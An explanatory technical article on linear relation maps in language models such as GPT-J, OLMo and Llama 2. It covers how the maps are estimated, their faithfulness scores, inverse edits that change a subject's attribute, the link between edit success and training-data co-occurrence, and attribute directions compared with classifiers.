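# Editing attributes and steering language models with estimated relation maps

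## How a relation map is estimated from a language model

Language models store many facts, and the simplest kind of fact has three parts: a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). A relation map is a linear function that approximates how a model computes its internal vector for the object from its internal vector for the subject. Researchers estimate the map from a few examples of one relation, then use it to read facts out of the model or to change the model's output about a particular subject. Most of the founding work dates from 2022 to 2024 and concerns GPT-2, GPT-J and the early Llama models, which are small and old by current standards.

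GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, completes the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Suppose a researcher wants it to produce "guitar" instead, without rewording the prompt or retraining the model. Where to intervene depends on how the model produces "trumpet".

### From the name to the answer

GPT-J is a transformer, as are the other models discussed here. It cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through 28 layers. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds two updates to it:

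new state = old state + attention update + feedforward update

The attention update brings in information from the same token and the tokens before it, while the feedforward update uses only the token's own state. After the last layer, a decoding step converts the hidden state at the final token, "the", into a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens, and "trumpet" scores highest here. Because attention can't use later tokens, any information about trumpets in the state at "Davis" was computed without the words "plays the".

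Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J get from a subject's name to a fact about it, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They decoded the hidden state at the last token of the name and counted how many of its 50 top-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For the pianist Ferruccio Busoni, a late state in GPT-J yielded "music", "piano" and "composition". When they cancelled a run of early feedforward updates at that token in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%; cancelling attention updates instead reduced it by less than 30%. So in these models the early feedforward layers add facts about the subject to the last token of its name, regardless of which fact is needed to complete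 the prompt.

The same group then blocked the final token's attention to different parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect occurring at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches "the" first, and attention at "the" then extracts the matching attribute from "Davis". In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update at the final token had the answer as its top-scoring word.

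Later work has refined this account. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) summarise evidence that several mechanisms at the subject, relation and final positions make additive contributions to the answer. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models and found that the components also differ between model families: early feedforward layers mattered more in GPT and Llama models, as in the earlier account, but early attention layers mattered more in Qwen-based models. They measured both effects at the last token of the subject's name, which remains the natural place to look for a fact about the subject.

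### Eight derivatives and an average

Write s for the subject state, the hidden state at "Davis" after some chosen layer, and o for the last-layer state at "the", from which GPT-J decodes "trumpet". The rest of the computation, including the effect of the words "plays the", is a function F with o = F(s). F is far from linear. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how well a linear approximation would nevertheless do. Around one known subject s₀, a first-order expansion gives

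F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. The right-hand side expands to Js plus a constant vector, F(s₀) − Js₀.

A single expansion is only trustworthy near its own subject, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight. For each example subject sᵢ (Miles Davis, the tuba player Carol Jantsch and so on) they computed the Jacobian Jᵢ and the offset, and set

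W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

For each subject, the prompt begins with the other seven as completed examples, which makes the model likelier to name an instrument than to continue in some other plausible way. The averaging assumes that the nonlinear errors cancel out across subjects. Eight subjects were used partly because no more would fit on the graphics card, but for most relations the results levelled off after about five. W is computed from the model's derivatives, so the procedure involves no training.

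The map Ws + b has a flaw, which is that it changes too little from one subject to the next. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied W by a constant β:

o ≈ βWs + b

They used one value per model, 2.25 for GPT-J. Their explanation is that transformers normalise the scale of hidden states on the way into and out of these computations, so a derivative can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. When they followed F along the path between pairs of subjects, the true change was about 2.5 times the predicted one for the sport a person plays and about 4.2 times for capital cities.

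A rearrangement by Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, makes the need for β easier to see. With β = 1, the map's output is the average of F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ). The F(sᵢ) part is the same for every subject, and only the other part distinguishes Miles Davis from Carol Jantsch. If the shared part dominates, the map returns much the same instrument for everyone, and raising β strengthens the part that depends on the subject. (Rohweder and colleagues also rescale inside the offset, which keeps this split exact at every β. The original method leaves b alone.)

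The shared part still helps determine the answer. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, estimated a map for each of the two relations, and combined the shared part of the capital map with the subject-dependent part of the largest-city map. This hybrid produced the capital for 12 countries, as many as the unmodified capital map, while the shared part alone produced none. In this small test, the shared part determined the relation and the subject-dependent part identified the country.

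### How often the map agrees with the model

The standard score for a relation map is faithfulness, which is how often the top token decoded from the map's output matches the full model's top token for subjects outside the eight examples. Faithfulness measures agreement with the model rather than factual accuracy, but Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model completes correctly, so the two are the same in their results.

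Their dataset covers 47 relations and more than 10,000 subject–object pairs. Twenty-six relations are factual, eight concern common sense (the colour of a fruit), six are linguistic (the past tense of a verb), and seven record biases, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. In GPT-J almost half of the relations exceeded 60% faithfulness, averaged over 24 random draws of the eight examples. The spread is wide:

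| Relation | Distinct objects in the dataset | Faithfulness in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to its comparative | 57 | 98% |
| Country to its capital | 24 | 88% |
| Athlete to their sport | 5 | 76% |
| Person to their instrument | 6 | 59% |
| Person to their occupation | 31 | 49% |
| Company to its headquarters | 163 | 21% |
| Person to their father | 968 | 7% |
| Company to its chief executive | 287 | 6% |

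The relation between Miles Davis and the trumpet thus scores in the middle of the range. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the lowest scores, because the test includes only facts that GPT-J gets right. Hernandez and colleagues tried several other linear approximations on the chief-executive relation, and none did better than 6%. They suggest that when the possible answers are hundreds of names, the model uses a more complicated computation, perhaps spread over several layers.

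Setting the scaling factor β to 2.25 raises average faithfulness in GPT-J from 43% (without scaling) to 59%. Hernandez and colleagues picked the layer for each relation to make edits succeed, so maps tuned only for faithfulness might score somewhat higher.

A more serious problem is that the score depends only on the first token of the answer. The 69 universities in the dataset begin with only 37 different tokens, and the university relation scores 64%. When Rohweder and colleagues ran the same relation on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can match that answer without any information about where a person studied, so the university score is weak evidence that a map has captured the relation. Names also cause errors. For the actor Barry Sobel, their readout of the subject state produced associations with a rabbi, Henry Sobel.

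The overall pattern nonetheless held in OLMo-3-7B, where Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers, almost the same as in GPT-J. They suggest that a relation looks linear when the subject state already carries the answer prominently. They adapted the Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that averages the same kind of derivative over many unrelated prompts, and applied it to entities in the neutral phrase "is known for". The higher this readout ranked the model's answer, the higher the relation's faithfulness tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations), even though the readout used no information about the relation. They note that this evidence is correlational, and the prediction fails for relations with very few or very many possible answers.

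A linear map may exist even when faithfulness is low. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared the derivative method with a trained linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They tested relations about whole sentences, such as a sentence's tense or whether it is true. The classifier reproduced the models' answers well for both, while the derivative method came close only for truth. The derivative method was also sensitive to the choice of β and took about half an hour per relation for a single layer. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained affine maps on far more examples per relation in five newer models. They could read attributes of people, companies, films and buildings from subject states, with the best results at about 50% to 80% of the model's depth. The derivative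 method uses only eight examples per relation, but it misses some of the models' linear structure.

### Readable information and used information

A faithful map shows that "trumpet" can be recovered from the state at "Davis", but not whether GPT-J recovers it that way. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that holds a value it doesn't use. The network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. An observer can read i + j from the first unit with perfect accuracy, but changing that unit doesn't affect the output, which copies only the unit holding the full sum.

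Trained networks show the same gap. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, a classifier could read the count accurately from the states at the objects, but those states no longer affected the output. In middle layers, swapping these states flipped the output, even though a classifier could read little about the count from them.

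A relation map gives slightly better evidence about the model's computation than an ordinary trained classifier does, because its matrix consists of derivatives, which measure how the output responds when the subject state changes. But the derivatives cover only tiny changes around eight subjects, and faithfulness measures only whether the map's predictions match the model's. Hernandez and colleagues accepted that their maps might be merely correlated with the model's computation, so they also ran the maps backwards to edit the subject state.

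The basic tool for testing use is state replacement, which most papers call activation patching. In the running example, we first run GPT-J on "Cat Stevens plays the", which it completes with "guitar", and save the hidden state at "Stevens" after, say, layer 9. We then run "Miles Davis plays the", replace the state at "Davis" after layer 9 with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the output becomes "guitar", the copied state was enough to produce that answer in the new context.

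A state that is enough to restore a behaviour is not always necessary to maintain it, and a necessary state is not always enough to restore it, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For example, if two components can each supply the answer, either is sufficient, but corrupting only one has no effect. The result also depends on the pair of prompts. Swapping Cat Stevens for Miles Davis can locate whatever distinguishes the two musicians, but it cannot locate the parts of the model that determine that the answer should be an instrument, because both prompts ask for one. The layer matters too. The later the layer, the more information about Miles Davis attention has already carried to "plays" and "the", and replacing the state at "Davis" does not change that information.

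In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the choice of prompts determines what copying states between them can locate. Copying between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark. If both prompts are about the Colosseum, but one is for its city and the other for its country, copying locates where the model determines which attribute to recall.

Researchers can intervene at two positions in the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Editing the subject state at "Davis" is meant to change the entity's attribute, so that the model completes the same prompt with "guitar". Editing the state at the final position, "the", is meant to change which relation the model uses to complete the prompt. Researchers do this by inserting a relation vector. With a vector for birthplaces, the model would answer "Alton", the Illinois town where Davis was born, instead of "trumpet".

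## Changing an attribute by inverting the relation map

An inverse edit runs a relation map backwards. The researcher starts from an output state that decodes to "guitar", solves for the subject state that would lead to it, and inserts that state at "Davis" before the remaining layers run. Hernandez and colleagues used these edits to test their maps, because changes calculated from a map that merely agreed with GPT-J's answers would rarely alter the answer as intended.

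### Solving for the edit

The calculation needs a donor, meaning a second subject that already has the desired object. For "guitar" the donor is Cat Stevens. Write s and o for the subject state and the output state in the Miles Davis prompt, and s′ and o′ for the same two states in the Cat Stevens prompt. If the relation map describes both musicians, then

o = βWs + b

o′ = βWs′ + b

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the offset b:

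o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

Call the required change Δs = s′ − s. If W has an inverse,

Δs = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The researcher gets the two output states by running GPT-J on the two prompts, and estimates W from the eight example subjects. The researcher then adds Δs to the state at "Davis" and lets the later layers run as usual. Running the Cat Stevens prompt also produces s′, which the researcher could copy directly. Calculating Δs instead tests whether the outputs and the map alone can predict the change needed to make GPT-J respond as expected.

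If the map were exact and W were invertible, Δs would equal s′ − s, and the edit would completely replace Miles Davis's state at that position with Cat Stevens's. Real edits replace the state only partially because they use only part of W.

The experiments also depart from the derivation by leaving out the division by β. Hernandez and colleagues found that the change had to be larger to work well, so they set

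Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Reading facts out uses the slope βW, but editing uses W alone. For GPT-J, β is 2.25, so every edit is 2.25 times as long as the fitted map prescribes. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that W supplies a useful direction, but weak evidence that the fitted map gets the size of the change right. Hernandez and colleagues report that magnification is needed but don't explain why. One possible reason is that other positions in the prompt still hold information about Miles Davis, which a larger edit at "Davis" can outweigh.

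### Why a full inverse fails

The formula with W⁻¹ doesn't work in practice, and the singular value decomposition shows why. It writes any matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ

and so splits the action of W into three steps. Vᵀ measures the input along a set of perpendicular input directions. Σ multiplies each measurement by a non-negative number, its singular value. U then assembles the results along a set of perpendicular output directions. Where the singular value is large, a small movement of the subject state changes the output a lot. Where it is close to zero, even a large movement hardly matters.

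Running the map backwards divides by the singular values, so the directions that matter least to the output receive the largest changes. Take a map with just two coordinates, W = diag(2, 0.01), and a desired output change of (1, 0.05). The full inverse gives

Δs = (1/2, 0.05/0.01) = (0.5, 5)

An inverse of rank one keeps only the larger singular value and sets the other coordinate to zero:

Δs = (1/2, 0) = (0.5, 0)

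The target change in the second output coordinate was one-twentieth of that in the first, yet it accounts for almost the whole length of the full edit. If the 0.05 was an error and the right target was (1, 0), the full inverse has turned an output error of 0.05 into an edit error of 5. The edit is just as sensitive to errors in W. If the small singular value had been 0.02 instead of 0.01, the edit's second coordinate would have been 2.5. The rank-one edit produces an output change of (1, 0), which misses the target by only 0.05.

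Errors of this kind are unavoidable in GPT-J because W is an average over eight subjects and the computation it approximates isn't linear. Normalisation makes them worse because the next layer rescales the whole state before using it, so a very large component along an irrelevant direction shrinks the useful ones. Hernandez and colleagues say that the small singular values wash out the contribution of the meaningful ones.

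They therefore use a low-rank pseudoinverse, which inverts W only along the directions with the largest singular values. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and the number of directions they kept ranged from 17, for the gender associated with a first name, to 243, for the antonym of an adjective. The instrument relation used 198. As they raised the rank, edit success improved while the added directions were useful, then declined beyond a rank of about 256. Faithfulness also rose, but then stayed level. The two measures differ because applying W multiplies a coordinate by its singular value, so a tiny value contributes almost nothing, whereas inverting W divides by that value and makes the coordinate much larger.

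Ravfogel and colleagues found the same effect in a one-layer transformer they trained on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects. They fitted a linear readout for each relation and used its pseudoinverse to find the smallest change that would swap one attribute. The full pseudoinverse again added noise from small singular values. The cleanest edits came from truncating it to roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which such a model could memorise the facts. Their readouts came from regression rather than derivatives, so the benefit of truncation doesn't depend on how one obtains the map.

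Truncation also limits how much an edit can import from the donor. In the ideal linear case, the instrument edit would change the Miles Davis state along 198 directions, by the difference between the two musicians' states along those directions, enlarged by the missing division. The state's components along the other 3,898 directions would not change. The edit's specificity depends on how much of the subject's other information those directions hold, which we can't determine by measuring the new object alone.

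### Edit success across relations

Hernandez and colleagues tested the edits on the same relations they had used for faithfulness, again using only facts that GPT-J completes correctly. In each trial, they estimated the map from eight examples and edited the remaining subjects towards objects belonging to other subjects in the relation. They changed one hidden state per prompt, at the subject's last token after a single layer. An edit counted as a success only if the first token of the new object became the model's top prediction. They repeated this 24 times per relation with different examples and averaged the results.

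Mean edit success in GPT-J was 81%, compared with a mean faithfulness of 59%. Of the 46 relations with individual results, 24 scored above 90% and six scored below 50%.

| Relation | Possible objects | Layer edited | Faithfulness | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation to associated gender | 2 | 4 | 98% | 100% |
| Country to its capital | 24 | 3 | 88% | 99% |
| Country to its currency | 23 | 3 | 58% | 98% |
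| Verb to its past tense | 76 | 11 | 95% | 97% |
| Athlete to their sport | 5 | 6 | 76% | 94% |
| Person to their university | 69 | 4 | 64% | 91% |
| Person to their instrument | 6 | 9 | 59% | 76% |
| Person to their occupation | 31 | 8 | 49% | 66% |
| Company to its headquarters | 163 | 6 | 21% | 49% |
| Company to its chief executive | 287 | 6 | 6% | 31% |
| Person to their father | 968 | 8 | 7% | 28% |
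| Star to its constellation | 31 | 8 | 41% | 27% |
| Pokémon to its evolution | 44 | 7 | 15% | 25% |

A large set of possible objects makes editing harder in some cases, such as parents and chief executives, but it doesn't fully explain why success rates differ. Edits to the superlative of an adjective succeeded 99% of the time with 79 possible objects, while edits to constellations, with only 31, were among the least successful.

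The wording of the prompt made little difference to edit success. Success was 92% to 94% across four phrasings of the capital question, slightly lower than in the table. It was 90% for all three phrasings of the sport question and 55% to 58% across three phrasings of the occupation question.

Hernandez and colleagues also let GPT-J continue writing after some of the edits, and the text remained fluent. The edited Miles Davis prompt continued with "guitar live with his band". After an edit from Apple to Google, the prompt about who created Siri continued with "Google and it has become a huge success within Google Maps", where the later words also fit the new company. These were a few chosen examples that the researchers judged by reading, so they show that coherent continuations are possible but not how common they are.

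### Comparison with inserting whole vectors

An edit might succeed without using the relation. If the calculation simply wrote a vector meaning "guitar" into the state at "Davis", attention could carry that vector to the end of the prompt, and GPT-J might then output the word. Hernandez and colleagues checked for this by replacing the whole state at "Davis" with other vectors.

Two of the replacements contained the answer directly. One was o′, the output state from which GPT-J decodes "guitar" in the Cat Stevens prompt. The other was the decoder matrix's row for "guitar", which GPT-J compares with its final state when scoring that word. If inserting the answer were enough, both should have worked about as well as the inverse edit. But on the relations that Hernandez and colleagues plotted, the results of both replacements diverged from those of the inverse edit across layers.

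The remaining replacement was s′, the actual subject state of Cat Stevens. This is ordinary state replacement, and Hernandez and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because an ideal inverse edit would reconstruct s′. For the selected relations, the inverse edit was nearly as successful, and its success rose and fell at the same layers. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the maps capture something real about GPT-J's computation, because the edit was calculated from two output states and an averaged derivative, while s′ was a state that GPT-J had itself computed.

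None of these comparisons tests whether a random push of the same length would also change the answer, which matters because the edits are longer than the derivation prescribes. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) includes this control for a related edit, which moves an item within a hierarchy of concepts, such as locations. In Llama 3.2 3B, these edits succeeded 57% of the time, while random directions of matched length succeeded 0.3% of the time. The edits succeeded 47% of the time in the instruction-tuned version. Hernandez and colleagues used a different method and task, so these percentages aren't comparable with their GPT-J results. Still, the control makes it unlikely that edits of this general kind work only because of their size.

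### Why edits can succeed where predictions fail

Edit success exceeded faithfulness in 44 of the 46 relations. The exceptions were constellations and the comparative forms of adjectives. Some gaps were very large. For the relation between a task and the tool used to do it, faithfulness was 29% and edit success was 76%. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that a linear approximation can be good enough for editing even when it is too crude to reproduce the model's answers.

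The reason is that the two tests use the map differently. The faithfulness test replaces all the remaining layers of GPT-J with the map, so the map's output must decode to the right word, and errors in W, b and β all count against it. An edit uses the map only to compute a change to the subject state, and GPT-J's own later layers do the decoding. The offset b cancels out, and β is not used. The edited state need not match that of any real guitarist, as long as it is close enough for the model's ordinary nonlinear computation to produce "guitar". The edit also starts from a target, o′, that GPT-J itself computed.

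Hernandez and colleagues chose each relation's layer and rank for edit success and measured faithfulness at the same layer, which widens the gap between edit success and faithfulness.

Relations with high faithfulness tended to have high edit success. The correlation across relations was 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2-XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B. Hernandez and colleagues take this as a sign that maps which influence the model are also faithful to it. But the correlation is partly due to tuning, because they chose β to make the two measures agree as closely as possible. With β = 1, the correlation in GPT-J was only 0.58. Edit success doesn't depend on β, so the whole improvement comes from changes in faithfulness.

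When they instead chose each relation's layer and rank to maximise faithfulness, the correlation fell to 0.74. The maps often remain faithful at depths where editing no longer works. The deepest layer they selected for edit success was layer 11 of GPT-J's 28, but the map for the sport relation remained faithful from about layer 7 to layer 17.

Leakage, which also limits late state replacement, is the most likely cause of the earlier decline in edit success. The edit changes only one position, and if it comes too late, attention has already copied information from "Davis" to later tokens, where it continues to favour "trumpet". An error in the map could also cause the decline, but this is less likely because inserting the real s′, which doesn't involve the map, stopped working at similar depths.

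Faithfulness also collapses in later layers, but this seems to have a different cause. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that in those layers the state at the subject's name stops describing the subject and starts predicting the next word. They tested this by removing the relation's wording from the examples, so that the object immediately followed the name, as in "LeBron James basketball". Predicting the next word then meant predicting the sport, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

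### What could inflate the scores

The reported edit success for each relation comes from its best-performing layer and rank. Choosing the maximum from a large grid biases the result upwards, probably most where there are few test cases. The capital relation has 24 countries, eight of which are used to estimate the map, leaving 16 to test in each trial. Averaging over 24 draws of the examples reduces the effect of a lucky draw, but it doesn't remove the bias from choosing the best settings. Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own faithfulness scores on OLMo-3-7B, which they describe as in-sample estimates because they chose the settings on the subjects they scored. To get comparable results on a new relation, a researcher would first have to search for the right layer.

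Four of the relations have only two possible answers. They concern the gender associated with a name, an occupation or a personal characteristic, and whether an occupation is associated with someone young or old. Edit success on these four is between 94% and 100%. With two candidates, any change that displaces the current answer is likely to promote the other one, so these results are weak evidence that the edit is precise. Excluding them lowers mean edit success only from 81% to 79%.

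An uneven distribution of answers can cause a similar problem when there are more possible objects. The relation between landmarks and continents has five possible objects and 91% edit success, but 74% of its answers in the dataset are Antarctica.

First-token scoring is a more serious problem for edits than for faithfulness. When one of the 29 universities whose names begin with "University" is edited into another, the correct first token stays the same, so the score can't distinguish a successful edit from one that did nothing. This makes the 91% for universities hard to interpret. Parents' names overlap too. The 968 fathers' names begin with only 400 different tokens and the 962 mothers' names with 380, so even the low scores for these relations may be too high. Capitals, currencies and instruments don't have this problem, so their results are more informative.

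Rohweder and colleagues found a case where the criterion was misleading. On OLMo-3-7B, the maps for presidents' birth years and election years at first scored 100% for faithfulness, because the model's tokenizer separates a space from the digits after it and both the map and the model were predicting only the space. After the researchers moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness was 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. They didn't test edits, but the same error would make any edit between two years look successful.

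The most interesting weakness is that the best layer was sometimes very early. It was layer 3 for a country's capital, layer 1 for a country's language, and the input embedding, before any layer had run, for the gender of a name and the year of a president's election. The work of Geva and colleagues described above suggests that the feedforward layers have not yet added many of the facts about the subject at these depths. An edit there can't simply overwrite a stored capital, so it more plausibly changes the input from which later layers retrieve facts, leading them to retrieve facts about a different country.

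The test can't distinguish an edit that changes one attribute from one that swaps the entity, especially for relations in which every subject has its own object. Suppose a researcher edits the state at "Spain" so that GPT-J gives Paris as the capital. The edited state may represent a Spain whose capital is Paris, or it may just represent France. One continuation reported by Hernandez and colleagues suggests a swap. When they edited the prompt asking for the past tense of "close", GPT-J answered "walked". No reading of "close" has that past tense, so the edited state probably represented a different verb.

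As described earlier, Rohweder and colleagues found that a map for capitals still worked when they took its subject-dependent part from the largest-city relation. They also tried combining the offset for capitals with a subject-dependent part estimated from prompts about official currencies, which have nothing to do with cities. This map gave the right answer for six of the 12 countries that the original map got right. The matrices for different relations over the same subjects therefore share some content, possibly information about which country is in question. An inverse edit uses W and discards b, so it may well change that shared information too. Asking the edited model about the country's other attributes would reveal this, but edit success as defined here covers only the relation that the researcher set out to change.

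### Edit success and the training data

The number of possible objects only partly explains why some relations are weak in GPT-J. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for another explanation in models' training text. They hypothesized that a relation becomes linear, and therefore editable, once its subjects and objects appear together often enough there.

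Testing this requires a model whose training data is public. The researchers used two sizes of OLMo, an open model family released with its training text in the original order and with checkpoints saved during training. At eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to about 2 trillion tokens of training, they estimated relation maps for 24 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. They then searched the training text for about 10,000 names and terms and counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object. These counts only approximate how often the text states the fact, since a sequence can mention John Lennon and the Beatles without saying that he sang for them. They added GPT-J as a third model, using counts from its complete training set because they couldn't reconstruct the order of its training text.

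They preferred edit success to faithfulness as a measure of linearity because, early in training, a model often gives the same answer to every prompt. A map that always gives that answer will look faithful even if it contains no information about the subjects. Edits have to produce different objects for different targets, which a constant map can't do.

Edit success had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and objects occurred together. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59) were lower. Being famous thus seems to matter less than appearing alongside the relevant fact. Merullo and colleagues also looked for the average number of co-occurrences above which a relation's edit success exceeded 90%:

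| Model | Average co-occurrences of subject and object |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

These thresholds held throughout training. A relation with common enough pairs could already have a good map at the earliest checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens, while a rare one might still lack a good map after 2 trillion. Relations above the threshold were very likely to have high edit success, but some below it did too. The smaller OLMo model needed about four times as many examples as the larger one. This might be an effect of scale, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish that.

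Their percentages aren't directly comparable with the GPT-J results above. Their main measure is more lenient, and they use "hard causality" for the measure that Hernandez and colleagues used, the share of edits that make the target the model's top prediction. They also fitted β separately for each relation, and didn't require the model to know the eight examples used to estimate a map. In a separate check on OLMo-7B, maps estimated entirely from examples that the model answered wrongly worked about as well as maps estimated from examples it answered correctly.

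Frequency might matter because models learn common facts better. Merullo and colleagues compared edit success with the model's accuracy when given five examples in the prompt. They found a correlation of 0.74 in OLMo-7B, slightly weaker than the correlation between edit success and co-occurrence. In the finished model, edit success and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average. Knowing a fact and having an editable map for it usually go together, so it is hard to separate the effect of frequency on one from its effect on the other.

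Accuracy and edit success differ widely in a few cases. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edit success was only 44%. A star and its constellation occurred together about 21 times on average in the entire training set. The relation between products and the companies that make them showed a similar gap, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how the models answer these questions. For stars, the names may be part of the explanation, since the dataset includes designations such as "rho01 Cnc", in which "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer. A model could expand the abbreviation without storing anything about the star. Rohweder and colleagues found that in OLMo-3-7B the state for this name was associated with "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised control of machine tools. An edit that assumes the model has stored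 an ordinary fact about the star would fit such a state poorly.

The opposite mismatch appeared during training. At one checkpoint, the relation between foods and their countries of origin had an edit success of 65% but an accuracy of only 42%, so edits could already direct the model to a particular country even though it often named the wrong one without an edit. Further training closed such gaps.

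Merullo and colleagues then tested the reverse, whether the quality of a relation map could be used to estimate how often a term had appeared in training. Such estimates would be useful for models whose weights are public but whose training data is not. They trained a regression on features of OLMo-7B, including edit success, faithfulness and the probability of the correct answer, and tested it on relations left out of its training. Its estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points better than a regression that used only the model's answers and their probabilities. The strict version of edit success was the most important feature, and scrambling it lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

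The regression also transferred between models. When it was trained on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of objects, compared with 42% using answer probabilities alone. Individual estimates could be far off. It estimated that the name of the constellation Boötes occurred nearly a million times, but the true count was 2,817. For Princess Diana, it estimated 5,826 occurrences based on Prince William and 131 based on Prince Harry, but the true count was 27,094. It was also little better than guessing the average at predicting how often a subject and an object occurred together, the quantity most closely related to edit success in the main study.

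All of this evidence is correlational. To show that co-occurrence causes a relation to become linear, a researcher would have to retrain the same model with the frequencies changed, which Merullo and colleagues considered too expensive. The correlation was also weaker outside factual relations. It was 0.42 for eight commonsense relations in OLMo-7B, possibly because word counts are a poor guide to how often a text conveys such knowledge. For example, a text can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history".

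On the newer OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness across 28 relations, lower than the 0.57 for object frequency alone. They measured faithfulness instead of edit success, and counted words that shared a document instead of a training sequence, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Their test on individual countries is closer to the original hypothesis. The capital map was right for seven of the nine countries from the standard dataset, but for only five of 13 additional countries that are rarer in text, even though the model itself gave all 22 capitals correctly. The errors included returning Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco.

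## Attribute directions compared with trained classifiers

Researchers must calculate a separate inverse edit for every pair of subject and donor. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024) used the inverted relation map to compute a single unit vector for each relation and object, such as "located in France". This attribute direction can be reused for any city. It also works as a classifier, since the states of French cities should point along it more strongly than those of other cities. Chanin and colleagues could therefore test how well the same vector recognises and changes an attribute, and compare it on both tasks with directions from ordinary classifiers.

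### From France to Germany

To build the directions for countries, they estimate a relation map from 20 cities, spread as evenly as possible across countries. They use only prompts the model completes correctly. Unlike the original map, theirs stops before the last layer. It runs from layer 17 to layer 21 in Llama 2 7B and from layer 14 to layer 20 in GPT-J. Its output is the average state over all the tokens of the object's name, so that "South Africa" and "South Korea" don't both reduce to "South".

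For each training city in France, they take the object state o, subtract the offset b and apply the low-rank inverse, written W†. They then average the results and scale the average to unit length:

u = average of W†(o − b)

v = u / ‖u‖

The link with inverse edits becomes clear if we subtract the vector for France from the one for Germany before scaling. The offset cancels, leaving

u(Germany) − u(France) = W†(ō(Germany) − ō(France))

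where ō is the average object state for each country. This is an inverse edit that uses averages in place of one subject and one donor. Scaling to unit length breaks the exact match and discards what the map implied about the size of the edit. Little is lost, because the size was the part that Hernandez and colleagues had to correct anyway.

The model completes "Paris is located in the country of" with "France". To change the answer to "Germany", Chanin and colleagues subtract the old direction from the state at "Paris" and add the new one, at every layer:

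Δs = α‖s‖(v(Germany) − v(France))

Here s is the state at "Paris" after the edited layer, and α sets the strength of the edit, with a value of 0.075 for Llama 2 7B and 0.05 for GPT-J. If the two directions are perpendicular, their difference has length √2, so each change in Llama 2 is about 11% as long as the state. The changes accumulate because each layer adds its updates to the state it receives. Editing every layer prevents later tokens from picking up information about France from an unedited state at "Paris".

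Classification uses the same vectors. The predicted country is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with the city's subject state.

### Results on Llama 2 and GPT-J

Chanin and colleagues compared attribute directions with two other ways of getting a unit vector from subject states. The first uses a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between examples with and without an attribute. Its direction is perpendicular to that boundary. The second averages the states of the training subjects that share an object.

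| Direction | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 7B, edit success | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT-J, edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute direction | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Attribute direction from the final layer, first token only | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Averaged states | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

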